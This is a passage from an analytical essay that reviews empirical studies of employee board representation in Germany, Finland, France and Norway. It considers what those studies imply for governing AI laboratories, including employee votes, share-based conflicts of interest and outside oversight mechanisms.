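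**Investment** did not fall, although the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers with control rights would turn the firm's assets into income for themselves. Companies with employee directors had an estimated 56–80% more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker. The margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be close to zero, but a large fall looks unlikely.

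**Profits** showed no detectable effect in either direction. The data did not include dividends, because most of these companies were not listed.

Jäger and colleagues suggest that employee directors may take a longer view than shareholders, but also mention that they may help managers pursue growth for its own sake, using money that shareholders would rather receive as dividends. The results are consistent with both explanations. The difference would matter a great deal at an AI laboratory, where staff and executives who enjoy building larger models might gladly outvote a cautious investor.

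### A voice without a veto in Finland

Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991. Workers in companies with at least 150 employees could ask for representation and negotiate its form with the company. The two sides usually agreed on an advisory council. If they could not agree, workers got 20% of the seats on a board or management group that the company selected. Their representatives had no say over hiring, dismissing or paying managers.

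Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared Finnish companies above and below the 150-employee threshold before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% more in the companies the law covered, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. Pay rose slightly, and profit margins did not change. The yearly chance that a worker left involuntarily and was then without a job fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so job protection might matter less in normal years.

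Workers did not become significantly less likely to leave by choice. This counts against the theory, based on Hirschman's work, that people who can speak up are less likely to quit. Harju and colleagues think the gains came from better information. Representatives said in interviews that they saw their job as improving communication and did not believe they had direct power over decisions. These results give a laboratory little reason to expect that a staff council would stop researchers leaving for a rival, but a council might help it learn about problems sooner.

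Results from other countries are similarly modest. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) studied a 2015 French law that extended employee directors to companies with 1,000 employees. Workers became less likely to lose or leave their jobs, companies used fewer temporary contracts, and performance did not suffer. In Norway, people earn more at companies with employee directors, but *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* attributes this to the companies' size and unions, and finds that the directors themselves make little difference after accounting for both.

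### Why employee directors change so little

Employee directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders' directors can outvote them. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, give this as one reason why employee directors have small effects. They add that many European workplaces already consult staff informally, and that unions and labour laws may deal with the problems employee directors would otherwise address.

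Employee directors can lose further influence when board committees make decisions without them. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025), in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, found that French employee directors had limited access to committees, and found no effect on company performance. At OpenAI, a committee can halt a release, so an employee director who did not sit on it could miss the most important safety decisions.

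A minority can have more power on a divided board. If employees elected two of seven directors and the other five always agreed, the employees' directors would lose every dispute by five votes to two. But if the other five split three to two, the employees' directors could join the smaller side and win by four votes to three. Shareholders' directors on German boards usually want much the same thing, while Anthropic's charter deliberately splits the choice of directors between a trust and the founders. Two employee seats at Anthropic might therefore change far more decisions than the German results suggest, for better or worse.

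These studies are also of limited use for judging Anthropic's existing employee vote, because none of them examined a right like it. That vote could determine who holds the deciding seat on the board.

### Proposals for AI companies

In *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project recommends that AI companies develop ways to give workers and users a significant voice. Worker-run committees could take part in decisions that managers usually make alone, and employees could elect directors as they do in Germany. The project wants these bodies to include as many kinds of workers as possible, from elite engineers to testers and support staff.

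The Finnish study is some evidence for the committees, if they mainly pass on information. Including support staff also makes sense, because they are more likely than star researchers to need protection from layoffs, and job security is the most consistently measured benefit.

The project's case for employee directors goes further than the evidence. The project cites research showing that codetermination increases investment, and presents this as a defence against short-term thinking. The German estimates do suggest an increase, but they are imprecise and come mostly from companies with fewer than 500 employees. It is also unclear whether an AI laboratory needs governance that increases investment. Investment that might give a car manufacturer a better factory would probably give a laboratory more chips and faster development, which many people who want new governance hope to restrain.

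Other proposals go beyond consultation. *Towards a right to shape AI* (Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, 2026) proposes requiring all companies with at least 50 employees, not just AI laboratories, to give workers a third of board seats. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants AI firms to bring workers' critical judgement into every decision, because developing AI constantly raises new questions about its aims. This would catch problems that a board that meets every few months would miss. But deliberation takes time, and BigScience's working groups struggled to reach consensus even with a single model to build. Ferreras's idea seems most practical for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run.

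### Well-paid staff with shares and other offers

Most of the measured benefits went to workers who feared losing their jobs. A leading AI researcher can find a new job within days, so a rule that makes layoffs less likely matters little to her. She may also dislike majority decisions about pay. Economists worry, Burdín notes, that worker-managed firms pay their members too equally and lose the most able ones. If a laboratory's staff voted to cap salaries at $500,000, the few researchers with offers of $5 million would have a strong reason to leave.

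Scarce researchers already have influence because they can threaten to leave, which could make employee directors less useful. But the same threat could also make these directors more effective than their German counterparts. An employee director has only one vote, but other directors would take seriously a warning that 200 researchers will leave over a decision. The studies do not show which effect would be larger, because few of the workers they covered had that kind of leverage.

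Valuable shares create a conflict of interest that ordinary wages do not. If a safety delay reduced a laboratory's value by 4%, an engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000, while a support worker with $50,000 would lose $2,000. Allocating votes in proportion to shares, rather than one per employee, would give the richest employees more influence. Employee shares with extra votes, like those at Ginkgo Bioworks, also give the most power to the employees who own the most. OpenAI's staff had a share sale at stake when they demanded Altman's return in 2023, whereas the employees in these studies rarely had anything comparable to lose.

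Paying staff in cash would weaken this conflict but bring back the horizon problem. Employees who expected to leave in three years would have little financial reason to care about the laboratory's value in ten. A compromise would be to pay them partly in shares that they can sell only several years after they leave. This would make them care about later accidents and lawsuits as well as the next product, but not about harm for which the company never has to pay.

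### The people outside the firm

The studies measured wages, jobs, investment, productivity, profits and survival, but not whether companies with employee directors did less harm to outsiders. This is the largest gap in applying the studies to AI, because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt will never work for the laboratory that built it.

A staff vote does not necessarily prevent a release that is bad for the public. Suppose releasing a model would raise a laboratory's value by $500 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release would be bad for society. If 5,000 employees own a fifth of the company in equal shares, each gains $20,000. If the expected damage falls equally on eight billion people, each employee bears about 12 cents of it. Employees who considered only their own interests would vote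 unanimously for the release.

People also vote for reasons other than their own interests. Thousands of Google employees signed petitions against a military contract that would have earned their employer money. Staff are also often the first to know that a test has gone wrong, and the Collective Intelligence Project argues that they represent broader interests than executives and major shareholders do. But voters who mean well can still lack a mandate to decide for others. Some citizens would have wanted Google to help their armed forces, and nobody had elected its engineers to represent them. Professors also lack a mandate from students and taxpayers when they vote on matters that affect them.

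Employees may therefore be most useful as a source of information and objections, with someone else representing the public. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a US Senate candidate's platform, proposes that the public appoint or elect a majority of directors at frontier AI companies. This answers the objection about mandates, but a government that appointed the majority could direct the technology for its own purposes.

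The Collective Intelligence Project's suggestions are milder. Besides proposing councils of experts and ordinary people, it describes evaluation juries, which would judge whether a model's social effects were acceptable, and a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop certain violations of the company's mission. Executives could ignore the findings of a jury without binding power. The holder of a golden share could force them to stop, but would need to learn of the violation in time, probably from employees. The laboratory would therefore need to let staff report concerns directly to the holder and protect them from dismissal for doing so.
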